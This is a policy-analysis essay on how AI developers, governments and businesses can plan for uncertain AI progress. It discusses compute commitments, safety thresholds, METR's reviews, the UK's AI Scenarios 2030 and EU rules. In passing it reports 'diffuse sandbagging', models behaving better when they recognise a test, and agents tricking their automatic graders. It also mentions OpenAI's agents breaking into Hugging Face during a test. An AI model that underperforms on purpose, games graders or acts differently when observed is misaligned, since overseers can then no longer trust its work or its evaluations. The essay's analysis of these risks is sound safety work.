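Anthropic has since committed to spending much more on compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The payments therefore average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue has to rise about 75% from its third-quarter rate to cover these payments alone. So the plan needs revenue to keep growing for a while, but by far less than tenfold a year.

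Most of these payments are probably fixed. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion or had to pay it even if it didn't use the capacity. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

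Suppliers carry some of the risk. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom's chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the chips sell for. If $40 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the financiers would lose $11 billion.

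Anthropic can also issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom, at 9% interest, to cover lease payments. If it misses the notes' revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, adding about $1.7 billion a year if all the notes were issued. But at the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines, about twice what it owes over the following year.

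OpenAI has committed more than Anthropic relative to its revenue. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when revenue was running at about $20 billion a year. That is 70 times annual revenue, compared with about 13 times for Anthropic a year later, though the totals don't count quite the same kinds of agreement. Current spending is easier to compare. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 and bring in about $35 billion, which is $1.43 of compute spending per dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent 55 cents per dollar in the first half of the year.

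Amodei told Patel that some companies seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". The Decoder, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't really understand the risks*, took the remark as aimed at OpenAI. OpenAI's bet could pay off if demand for AI keeps exceeding supply, because it will have the capacity to serve customers whom a more cautious rival turns away. But if revenue growth is delayed by a year, OpenAI will need new money from investors much sooner than Anthropic.

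### Setting thresholds before the capability arrives

A safety threshold is a level of capability at which a developer wants stronger safeguards. A developer that starts building those safeguards only when a model reaches the threshold has to either pause until they are ready or use the model without them. For AI that speeds up AI research, a check just before public release is too late, because the danger begins when the developer's own staff start using the model.

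Tests also need a safety margin, because models improve between tests. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months of other improvements. Effective compute has grown about 18-fold a year, so models reach the fourfold mark in a little under six months, and the two rules require tests about equally often. If that growth doubled on a logarithmic scale, models would reach the mark in under three months, and effective compute would grow 18-fold between tests for a developer that still tested every six months. That developer should therefore strengthen its safeguards once an 18-fold increase in effective compute could bring a model to the dangerous level, even if the model passes its tests.

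Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy became less binding with version 3, released in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that earlier versions listed the safeguards required at each capability level and committed the company to pausing if it didn't have them. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry and won't promise to follow alone. Holden Karnofsky, giving his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the company had warned it might do so if other developers didn't adopt similar commitments.

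*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two alternative thresholds for AI-driven research in Anthropic's current policy. Anthropic meets the first if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It meets the second if it observes or expects a year of progress that would have taken two years without significant help from AI. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that speedup, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition in April after readers found the original wording unclear. Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity, for the reasons Cotra gave.

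OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework also has two levels. A model is "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be that, for several months, a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

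Anthropic's threshold comes earlier, but OpenAI's has the stricter consequence. If safeguards take six months to build, a company moving at twice the old pace makes a year of old-pace progress in the meantime, and one moving at five times the old pace makes two and a half years. OpenAI's threshold may also be very far away. With the equal splits that Cotra used, compute growing at its old rate would supply half a year of progress per year. To reach five years of progress per year, better methods would have to arrive nine times as fast as before, which would require researchers to work 81 times faster. A developer could lose control of its research well before that, so OpenAI's halt would be more useful if it applied at a lower speed.

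### METR's May 2026 review

In its first risk report under the new policy, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

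METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the section's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. The lowest answer in the employee survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Fifteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen "unlikely", and their answers would have looked unanimously reassuring to Anthropic.

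Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been judging a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not contact the employees who gave the reassuring answer. One of the five never directly changed their answer, and METR objected to Anthropic counting that employee's response as a no. Employees also read at the start of the survey that it was one of the company's main inputs on "ruling out" the dangerous level.

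The larger flaw was in Anthropic's argument that a model unable to fully automate research was low-risk. AI could do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still set the direction, and METR thought progress could then accelerate enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence that the report lacked: its own tests, and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. But a developer deciding whether to start using a model doesn't yet have evidence from months of use. The review lasted from 6 March to late April and did not cover Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had built by then. METR recommended a larger survey with an answer below 1%, and earlier indicators such as trends in algorithmic efficiency.

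### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

In August, Anthropic reported that the acceleration in progress was still below a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed that threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't. According to thezvi, Cotra thought it now had, based on METR's separate study of the company and the wording of the policy. Rodriguez writes that Toby Ord read the same public scores as showing progress only 1.4 times as fast, once he allowed for the larger training run behind the Mythos models.

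Anthropic then changed its position within days. In a share-listing document of 2 November, it said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, it said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it believed this model did not meet the threshold, but was uncertain. A day later, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The last two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's whole research effort.

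Outsiders can't check the determination. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects, and METR wasn't free to publish the forecasts it saw. The data alone wouldn't be enough to decide the question, because the margin of error around METR's public estimate extends well above and below two. The condition that the trend lead to even greater acceleration has the least public support, because Anthropic's progress has followed roughly a straight line since October 2025.

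Anthropic was right to take expected acceleration into account. In October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it said this had already happened. A developer that waits until it is certain that progress has doubled in speed will act too late. It would do better to start building safeguards when it estimates that progress is, for example, 1.5 times as fast, and to use the doubling threshold to decide whether to pause until the safeguards are ready.

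Anthropic's plans for this stage, set out in the policy, include recording all critical development work and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. The company also plans alignment assessments that examine a model's internal workings, and safeguard tests that find more weaknesses than all participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. In its filing, however, it said only that it was "evaluating the implications".

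Three weeks later, Anthropic announced practical measures along with its training delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues and begun replacing other companies' software with its own. Anthropic had aimed to have serious security measures in place by the time it reached the threshold, but some of the work was still under way afterwards, which is a good reason to start earlier next time.

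### Safety research for fast progress

Developers who expect fast progress have more reason to use safety methods that work on current models, as in DeepMind's "anytime" approach. They can monitor what models do, restrict what models can access, attack them to find weaknesses and examine their internal workings.

Fast progress also makes it more important to automate safety research. Suppose AI doubles the pace of capabilities research but makes safety research only 1.3 times as fast. In two years, capabilities research would make as much progress as it used to make in four years, while safety research would make only 2.6 years' worth. To keep up, the developer would need at least 50% more safety researchers. Anthropic's transfer of staff helps both by adding safety researchers and by leaving fewer people to work on capabilities, since many of the first people it moved came from capabilities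 teams.

Safety research may well be harder to automate than capabilities research because its results are harder to evaluate. Rodriguez reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR of promising directions found because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". A bad idea in capabilities research usually gets a poor test score, but a bad alignment method may look fine until a model faces a situation where it could do serious harm.

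Checking therefore limits how much automation can help. Suppose AI proposes 100 alignment methods, of which 10 work, and human reviewers approve all 10 but also mistakenly approve a tenth of the 90 that don't. Nearly half of the 19 approved methods then don't work. If AI proposed a thousand methods, reviewers would find ten times as many that work, but they would have ten times as much to check, and the same proportion of approved methods would fail. Better ways to test alignment methods are probably more useful at this stage than more methods.

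The AI doing the work could also be part of the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model quietly does worse work than it could across many tasks, as a possible route to catastrophe, though it judges safeguards would probably prevent the harm. The August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review can find mistakes with little effort, but it can't show that Claude is trustworthy. People need to check a sample of the work themselves, preferably including tasks whose answers they already know.

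In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher within four years, and promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured so far. The team's leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Amodei's example shows why this could happen again. When demand exceeds the forecast, serving customers takes compute away from research, and safety teams may run short just as AI is spreading fastest. A developer that expects to automate alignment should reserve the compute in advance.

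### The case for slower theoretical work

Most methods that work on current systems depend on observing what models do in tests. They may fail if a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual, a possibility that Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation. They may also fail if models become so capable that people can't tell good work from bad. Theoretical researchers study what would make an AI system safe in situations nobody has tested, and their results could outlast current training methods.

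Theoretical work can take a decade, so its value depends on how soon general AI arrives. Metaculus puts the chance of general AI by October 2036 at 75%, which leaves a ten-year programme with about a quarter of its value. Ord's median of 2038 leaves it with more than half. The choice of forecast therefore changes the value of theory about twofold, but whether a field is neglected or crowded makes a bigger difference. This calculation undervalues theory a little because it assumes that partial results are worth nothing.

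Fast progress could help some theoretical work. Models have become strong at mathematics, and a computer can check a formal proof, so people don't need to trust the AI that wrote it. People would still have to decide which statement to prove and whether it describes a real AI system, which may take years. Researchers who begin now could have good questions ready when models can answer them. A developer can reasonably put most of its safety budget into methods it can use soon and still support a small theoretical group, as DeepMind does with some of its slower research.

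### Which choices hold up if progress slows

Better security is useful at almost any pace of progress, because current models are already worth stealing and hackers can use current AI to look for flaws. Monitoring and better tests remain useful too, because companies will go on using today's models for years. Setting thresholds early does little harm if progress slows, provided that crossing one leads to preparation rather than an expensive halt. Theoretical work becomes more valuable in a slowdown, since researchers get the time they need. Automated alignment research would gain less because it depends on better models, but work on checking AI's output would still help people use current models better.

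Buying compute is the riskiest choice for developers, although they have some protection. If better models stopped being worth the cost of training them, Anthropic could in principle serve about 3.7 times as many customers with the same chips, because serving paying customers accounts for only about 27% of its compute spending. Even if prices then halved, its revenue would rise by about 85%, slightly more than it needs to cover its payments up to 2030. But Anthropic would have to find those customers while rivals with idle chips competed for them.

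A right to cancel or postpone an order would be more reliable protection. Suppose a developer signs a $100 billion contract for compute, with a 20% chance that progress slows and the compute earns only $40 billion. A right to cancel without penalty would save $60 billion in that case, so the developer could justify paying up to $12 billion for it in advance. Suppliers will charge more for this right once they expect a slowdown too, so developers should negotiate it while suppliers are still confident of continued progress.

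## Plans for governments

A developer can rewrite its safety policy within weeks when AI improves faster than expected. A government usually has to pass or amend a law and then wait for the law to take effect, so it has to decide further ahead and on weaker evidence.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report, which is the second in a series that governments began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

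If a government had decided early in 2024 to control frontier AI by limiting the size of pretraining runs, it would have achieved little, because most of the gains over the next two years came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A government that wanted proof that AI agents could break into a company on their own before acting would have had to wait until July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

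A United Nations scientific panel has since warned of the same dilemma, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. The panel's warning is not fully independent of the earlier report, because Yoshua Bengio chaired that report and co-chairs the panel.

Bengio and colleagues think that progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically, and they illustrate this range with the OECD's four paths. They calculate that if the time horizon at 80% success keeps doubling every seven months, AI could do tasks that take several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The 2027 projection was out of date within months. Their evidence stops in December 2025, and by May 2026 METR had estimated the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

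They also report a pilot survey that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Even an 8% chance would justify a precaution that costs less than 8% of the loss it would prevent.

The dilemma is worst for measures that are hard to undo. If a government hires twenty people to test AI models and there is little for them to do, it can give them other work. A badly designed licensing system is harder to remove, because companies will have adapted to it.

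### How *AI Scenarios 2030* works

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials a method for planning without knowing how fast AI will progress. The Office wrote it with the AI Security Institute and the government's technology department as a shared baseline for every ministry. The Office had created an earlier set of scenarios in 2023 but did not publish them until April 2025, and it published this complete rewrite 14 months later.

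The method begins with six "critical uncertainties", which are factors that matter a great deal and are hard to predict:

- how capable AI becomes
- who controls and can use the best models
- whether AI systems stay secure and under control
- how widely people adopt AI
- how many workers it displaces
- how far countries cooperate

Each uncertainty has a scale from 1 to 5 between two plausible extremes for 2030. The 2023 version had five uncertainties, so the extremes alone gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team threw out the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five that were most varied and informative. In 2026 the team separated labour displacement from adoption, because wide use of AI doesn't necessarily eliminate many jobs.

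The scenarios follow three trajectories for AI capability. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in 2030. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and can do work that takes an experienced person a month or longer. If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Each of the first two trajectories has two scenarios, which differ in the other uncertainties.

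| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

More capable AI doesn't always displace more workers. The Open Frontier scenario has weaker AI than the Augmented Growth scenario but higher displacement, because its firms often use AI to replace staff, while most firms in Augmented Growth use it to produce more. A labour ministry that forecast only the pace of AI progress would miss the effect of how firms use AI.

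The five scenarios cover only a narrow range of slow outcomes. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than today's, and in both slow scenarios progress slows only after 2028. None of the five covers a plateau, or a slowdown that begins in 2027 because investors lose patience.

At the other end, the dates may be too late. The Government Office for Science cites a seven-month doubling time in its evidence annex. In Transformation Economy, AI can automate most remote work from 2029. With a four-month doubling time, AI could complete month-long tasks with 80% success early in 2028. The Office also appears to misdate METR's four-minute time horizon for GPT-4, giving March 2024 although the model was released in March 2023. Growth from four minutes to 12 hours by February 2026 means a doubling every 4.7 months if counted from March 2023, but every 3.1 months if counted from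 March 2024.

### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

The Office says that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is outside its scope. It argues that more data and calculation can't remove this kind of uncertainty, and that the future will combine elements of several scenarios or move from one to another. Because the scenarios can overlap, their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%. Leaving out probabilities also stops officials from preparing only for the most likely scenario.

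The drawback is that a treasury that can afford only one programme can't choose between one that helps in Slow Burn and one that helps in Take-Off without some view of how likely each scenario is. It can at least use the rule for precautions to calculate how likely Take-Off would have to be for the second programme to be worth its cost. If that probability is 2%, officials who disagree about AI may still agree to fund the programme.

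### Testing a retraining scheme

To stress-test a policy, officials imagine carrying it out in each scenario. They ask what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to start, stop or change today to make it work. They then look for actions useful in more than one scenario. The scenarios leave out any new UK policy so officials can add their own.

Suppose a ministry plans to offer displaced office workers a free one-year course in managing and checking AI systems, with 50,000 places a year.

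In Slow Burn, that is probably too many places on the course. Job losses are limited to the most junior and routine roles. There are also few new jobs in integrating and auditing AI, so the course could train more people than employers want. Some firms hire fewer people instead of laying off staff, so a scheme open only to people who have lost a job would miss graduates who never got one.

In the Open Frontier scenario, firms in technology, finance and professional services lay off junior staff and some middle managers. These workers generally find other jobs, but often at much lower pay. A training course helps them only if it leads to better jobs than they would have found without it, and the scenario has few such jobs. Temporarily topping up their wages might help more.

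The course works best in Augmented Growth, where many new jobs involve integrating and overseeing AI and unemployment stays stable. But more of the people who need it still have jobs. Many lose their skills by relying on AI and struggle when it fails, so the ministry would want to offer part-time courses too.

In Transformation Economy, the course prepares people for work that AI largely does itself. From 2029, most firms automate many of the jobs that can be done remotely, and only half of the people displaced find new work. The new jobs require manual skill, physical presence or human contact, or exist because the law forbids automating them. Courses in care work or a trade would be more useful, but they can't help everyone. If 100 people compete for 50 vacancies, training affects who is hired, but it increases the number hired only if some vacancies would otherwise go unfilled. The other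 50 people need an income, and the government has to find the money while income tax revenue is falling.

In the Take-Off scenario, retraining for office work is almost always pointless, because most people can no longer contribute much through cognitive work. Retraining for manual work may help only temporarily, since the scenario includes large-scale automation of physical labour by 2040. Someone who retrains as an electrician at 45 in 2030 could lose that job by 55.

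The test suggests replacing the ministry's original scheme with one that starts small, admits people who have never had a job, and offers courses in physical and care work as well as AI. Parliament would also give the ministry advance authority, which costs little until used, to expand the scheme and pay trainees' living costs if a trigger occurred.

If AI can do month-long tasks by early 2028, a scheme that takes a year to expand would have to start growing in early 2027. Governments will probably have more time than that, because adoption is slow. Bengio and colleagues report that AI coding assistants took one to four years to spread widely among software developers, and that medical AI often needs another three to five years after it matches doctors in research settings. So far they see no effect on total employment, only some signs of lower demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations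 such as writing. This pattern looks most like Slow Burn, so it supports starting the scheme small and opening it to people looking for their first job.

The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the scenarios. It treated highly capable AI as a given, so it used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, AI specialists and others about whether the results were credible and complete. The department thinks how the health system uses advanced AI matters more than whether such AI will exist. But because it left out the slow scenarios, it can't find out which of its plans would fail if progress slowed. For example, a hospital that stopped hiring clerks because it expected reliable AI would be short of staff in Slow Burn, where AI still needs people to step in and public opposition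 deters some uses in healthcare.

### A plateau with two endings

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, fills the gap by including slower progress. It also has five scenarios, which differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up or progress plateaus, and whether one actor dominates or several compete. Each has two endings, so officials can test a policy against ten outcomes.

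In its Plateau scenario, developers run out of high-quality data, AI agents learn to trick their automatic graders, and investors lose interest. Progress has largely flattened by late 2026. A leading company then tries one last, enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI stocks fall, and people have time to adapt to tools that keep getting cheaper. In the other, the run succeeds, but officials see it as an isolated success and ignore calls to regulate. Within months, a rival releases a similar model that anyone can download. Researchers break through its safeguards, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them to attack shops, logistics firms and local governments.

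The dates are already wrong, since METR's November measurements show no flattening. The second ending is still a useful test because it illustrates Leicht's warning that governments may relax during a plateau just before the next jump. A ministry could ask which of its AI teams it would close after two years of little AI progress, and how long it would take to rebuild them.

### Legal and technical clocks

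In July 2026 the European Union postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, some duties now begin on 2 December 2027 and others on 2 August 2028. The first date is about 16 months after the change took effect. If time horizons double every four months, they would double four times in that period. Illinois's AI audits start in 2028, at least 13 months after December 2026. The table shows how much time horizons would grow during each wait.

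| Wait | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties, July 2026 to December 2027 | 5-fold | 16-fold | 46-fold |
| EU duties, July 2026 to August 2028 | 12-fold | 65-fold | 310-fold |
| Illinois audits, December 2026 to January 2028 | 4-fold | 9-fold | 22-fold |

GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months, the best models would reach about three working months by December 2027, when the first EU duties begin, and about a working year by August 2028. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, before the first reasoning model. At the same doubling rate, the horizon would grow about a thousandfold in the 40 months between then and December 2027.

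Rules about how people use AI go out of date fairly slowly, because a 16-fold increase in AI's time horizon doesn't make AI 16 times as dangerous or a recruitment tool 16 times as unfair. For example, an employer should be able to explain why it rejected an applicant, whichever model it used. Rules that depend on a particular level of capability or computing power go out of date much faster.

### Rules that can keep up

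Laws often use training compute to decide which models to regulate, because officials can define it precisely. But Bengio and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises about 3-fold a year, with a range of 2-fold to 6-fold. If a law took effect 16 months after it passed, the compute needed to build a given model would fall in that time by a factor of about 4.4, and possibly by as much as 11. A threshold that just covered a dangerous model when the law passed would then miss an equally dangerous model built 16 months later.

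Legislators can deal with this by letting a regulator change the threshold within limits, for example by lowering it up to tenfold without a new law. Even an updated threshold would miss gains from letting a model reason for longer, because the extra reasoning uses computing power after training. A regulator would therefore also need test results.

Reporting duties give officials information sooner. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold important facts, and they use their best models internally before releasing them. If public models are three months behind internal ones and horizons double every four months, a regulator who sees only public models will underestimate the longest horizon by about 40%. A duty to report internal test results would remove most of that delay, and it doesn't depend on a forecast.

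Governments need people who can test a model at short notice. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities, and released it publicly on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. These cases show that officials can act before a public release when they have a specific concern. But a request relies on the company's cooperation, and a limited release gives little protection if nobody in government can run the tests.

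Governments save the most time by giving regulators powers that take effect when a trigger is met, because the legislature does its work in advance. For example, a law could let a regulator require independent audits 60 days after any model passes a specified test. Time horizons would grow about 1.4-fold in those 60 days, compared with 16-fold while companies wait for the first EU duties.

Such flexibility makes it harder for companies to plan, because the rules may change within two months, and a regulator with wide discretion may use it badly or under political pressure. A single noisy test result could also start an expensive process by mistake. The legislature can reduce these problems by limiting in advance what the regulator may do, requiring two different kinds of evidence, and making the power expire after a few years unless legislators vote to renew it. An expiry date also helps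 with one side of the evidence dilemma, the risk that early rules turn out to be useless, because such rules would lapse by default.

### Von der Leyen's remark on human reasoning

Officials who assume fast progress also have to defend that assumption in public. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

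The EU allocates 90% of its budget from the start, and less than 4% is flexible. She argued that the next budget should adapt more easily because nobody can know where innovation will have led by the time it ends.

On 10 November 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter asking her to withdraw the statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reports 73 signatories. The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces part of the letter, which says that the Commission, after a lengthy process, disclosed that her remark was based on statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The signatories called these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology".

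A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI in the following year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts suggested. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes the spokesperson as saying, "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios."

The reply fits her budget argument better than her words, since "we expect this to happen" is a forecast. By adding a date, she tied her strong case for a flexible budget to a weak argument she didn't need. A flexible budget is useful because the EU doesn't know how fast AI will improve, and it would be just as useful if progress stopped and the money was needed for floods.

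The scientists were right to object to her sources. Executives who sell AI and chips may be correct, but they profit when governments believe them, and she could have cited independent measurements of fast progress that METR had already published. The letter sets too high a standard, though, when it contrasts the executives' claims with "empirical evidence and formal proof", because no forecast of AI progress, fast or slow, can be formally proved.

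The events of 2026 don't settle the dispute, because "approach human reasoning" has no clear test. AI can now complete software tasks that take a skilled person a week, but it failed METR's open-ended research tasks.

In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) say that more than 200 scientists and scholars had signed the letter within a week of its appearance. They argue that such claims also influence spending. In its AI Continent plan, for example, the Commission expects the next frontier models to bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence, and the EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

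The strain on the grid is real, but this target doesn't depend on anything like human-level AI arriving in 2026. Tripling in five to seven years means growing by 17–25% a year, whereas OpenAI's data centres have roughly tripled their power capacity every year. They also cite nearly €200 million that the Commission paid for cloud services between 2020 and 2024, before von der Leyen spoke. Their evidence shows that the Commission is enthusiastic about AI, but not how much of its spending depends on a belief in fast progress.

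### Measures for any pace, and measures for one

Some measures, most clearly better cyber defence, are useful in all five of the British scenarios. AI-assisted attacks are prevalent even in Slow Burn, where defenders generally keep up, and attackers do better in Open Frontier, although AI is no more capable there than in Slow Burn. Hospitals and local councils can fix weaknesses in their systems now without knowing which scenario is coming. Skilled testing staff, incident reporting and better statistics on which jobs AI is changing are also useful in every scenario. Even if progress stops, officials will need all of these measures to deal with the AI that people already use.

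Other measures are worthwhile only if AI progresses at a particular pace. A large programme of public data centres would help in the Transformation Economy scenario, where Britain lacks computing power and its firms pay cloud providers elsewhere in Europe. In the Slow Burn scenario, compute doesn't limit adoption and an AI market correction arrives in 2028, so the same programme would probably lose money. The government could instead arrange planning permission and grid connections for several sites now, and decide later whether to build on them.

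Generous permanent payments to displaced workers would be justified in the Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios but mostly unnecessary in Augmented Growth. Setting up the payment system and starting at a low rate, as Korinek suggests for a basic income, would cost much less and could get help to workers a year or more sooner if mass layoffs came.

Rules can also depend on slow progress without anyone noticing. Requiring a person to approve each important AI decision protects the public as long as the person can judge it. In Take-Off, people almost always approve recommendations that they struggle to understand, so the requirement would cause delay and offer little protection. A regulator could check for this by occasionally planting errors among the decisions and counting how many the approvers catch.

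## Plans for businesses and engineers that use AI

Most companies buy access to AI models rather than build their own. To plan, they need to make assumptions about how fast the models will improve and how fast their own work can change.

An insurer that wants AI to settle simple claims might expect models to be reliable enough in 12 months, but need 18 months to clean up its records, rewrite its procedures and retrain the staff who check decisions. It would benefit in 18 months if it started preparing now, or in 30 if it waited for the model. But if the model took three years to arrive, starting now would leave the new procedures unused for 18 months. The insurer needs to consider both arrival dates to choose well when to start.

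### Why work could change slowly even if models improve quickly

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), makes the best-known case for slow change. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan separates four stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and this is the only stage that benchmarks measure. Companies then turn the method into products, such as an AI code editor. Some people start using the products, and eventually everyone else adapts.

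Unreliability slows the later stages. If a product works nine times in ten and mistakes are serious, someone has to check every result. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of hospital software for detecting sepsis, which looked accurate in its developer's tests. In real hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Companies learn about such failures mostly by using a product, which takes time however capable the model is. In fields such as medicine, regulators also want evidence of safety before they allow wider use.

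Reorganisation may take longest. Factories gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric motors. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their buildings around the flow of production and retrained their workers. *AI as Normal Technology* takes this view and predicts that AI's use in safety-critical work will lag decades behind what the models can do.

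Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't require AI progress to slow down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they found it strange that they had gained readers because GPT-5 disappointed people, since a weak model is no evidence for their thesis. By the same reasoning, the fast progress of 2026 is no evidence against it, but companies reorganising nearly as fast as the models improve would be.

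*AI as Normal Technology* recommends that governments reduce uncertainty and make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks. Resilience means being able to limit damage and recover from it, whatever its source, rather than relying on control over who has powerful models. A business can build resilience by keeping backups, a second supplier and staff who can do the job by hand. But the essay's case for patience doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, as a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out. Slow adoption also gives no protection from an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test, before any customer had adopted them.

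### How many firms use AI, and how much

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the share that said yes, which rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The share grew by about two-fifths in under eleven months. A time horizon that doubles every four months would grow sixfold in that period. If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, half of businesses will be using AI around the end of 2029.

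Large firms are much more likely to use AI than smaller ones. Among those with at least 250 employees, 40.7% use it, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in the spring, the rate was about 40% for information businesses and 14% for retailers. In healthcare, the rate rose from 18.1% to 27.6%, faster than the average, even though regulation might be expected to hold AI back. But the survey question covers any business function, so a clinic that uses AI only for billing counts as much as one that uses it for diagnosis.

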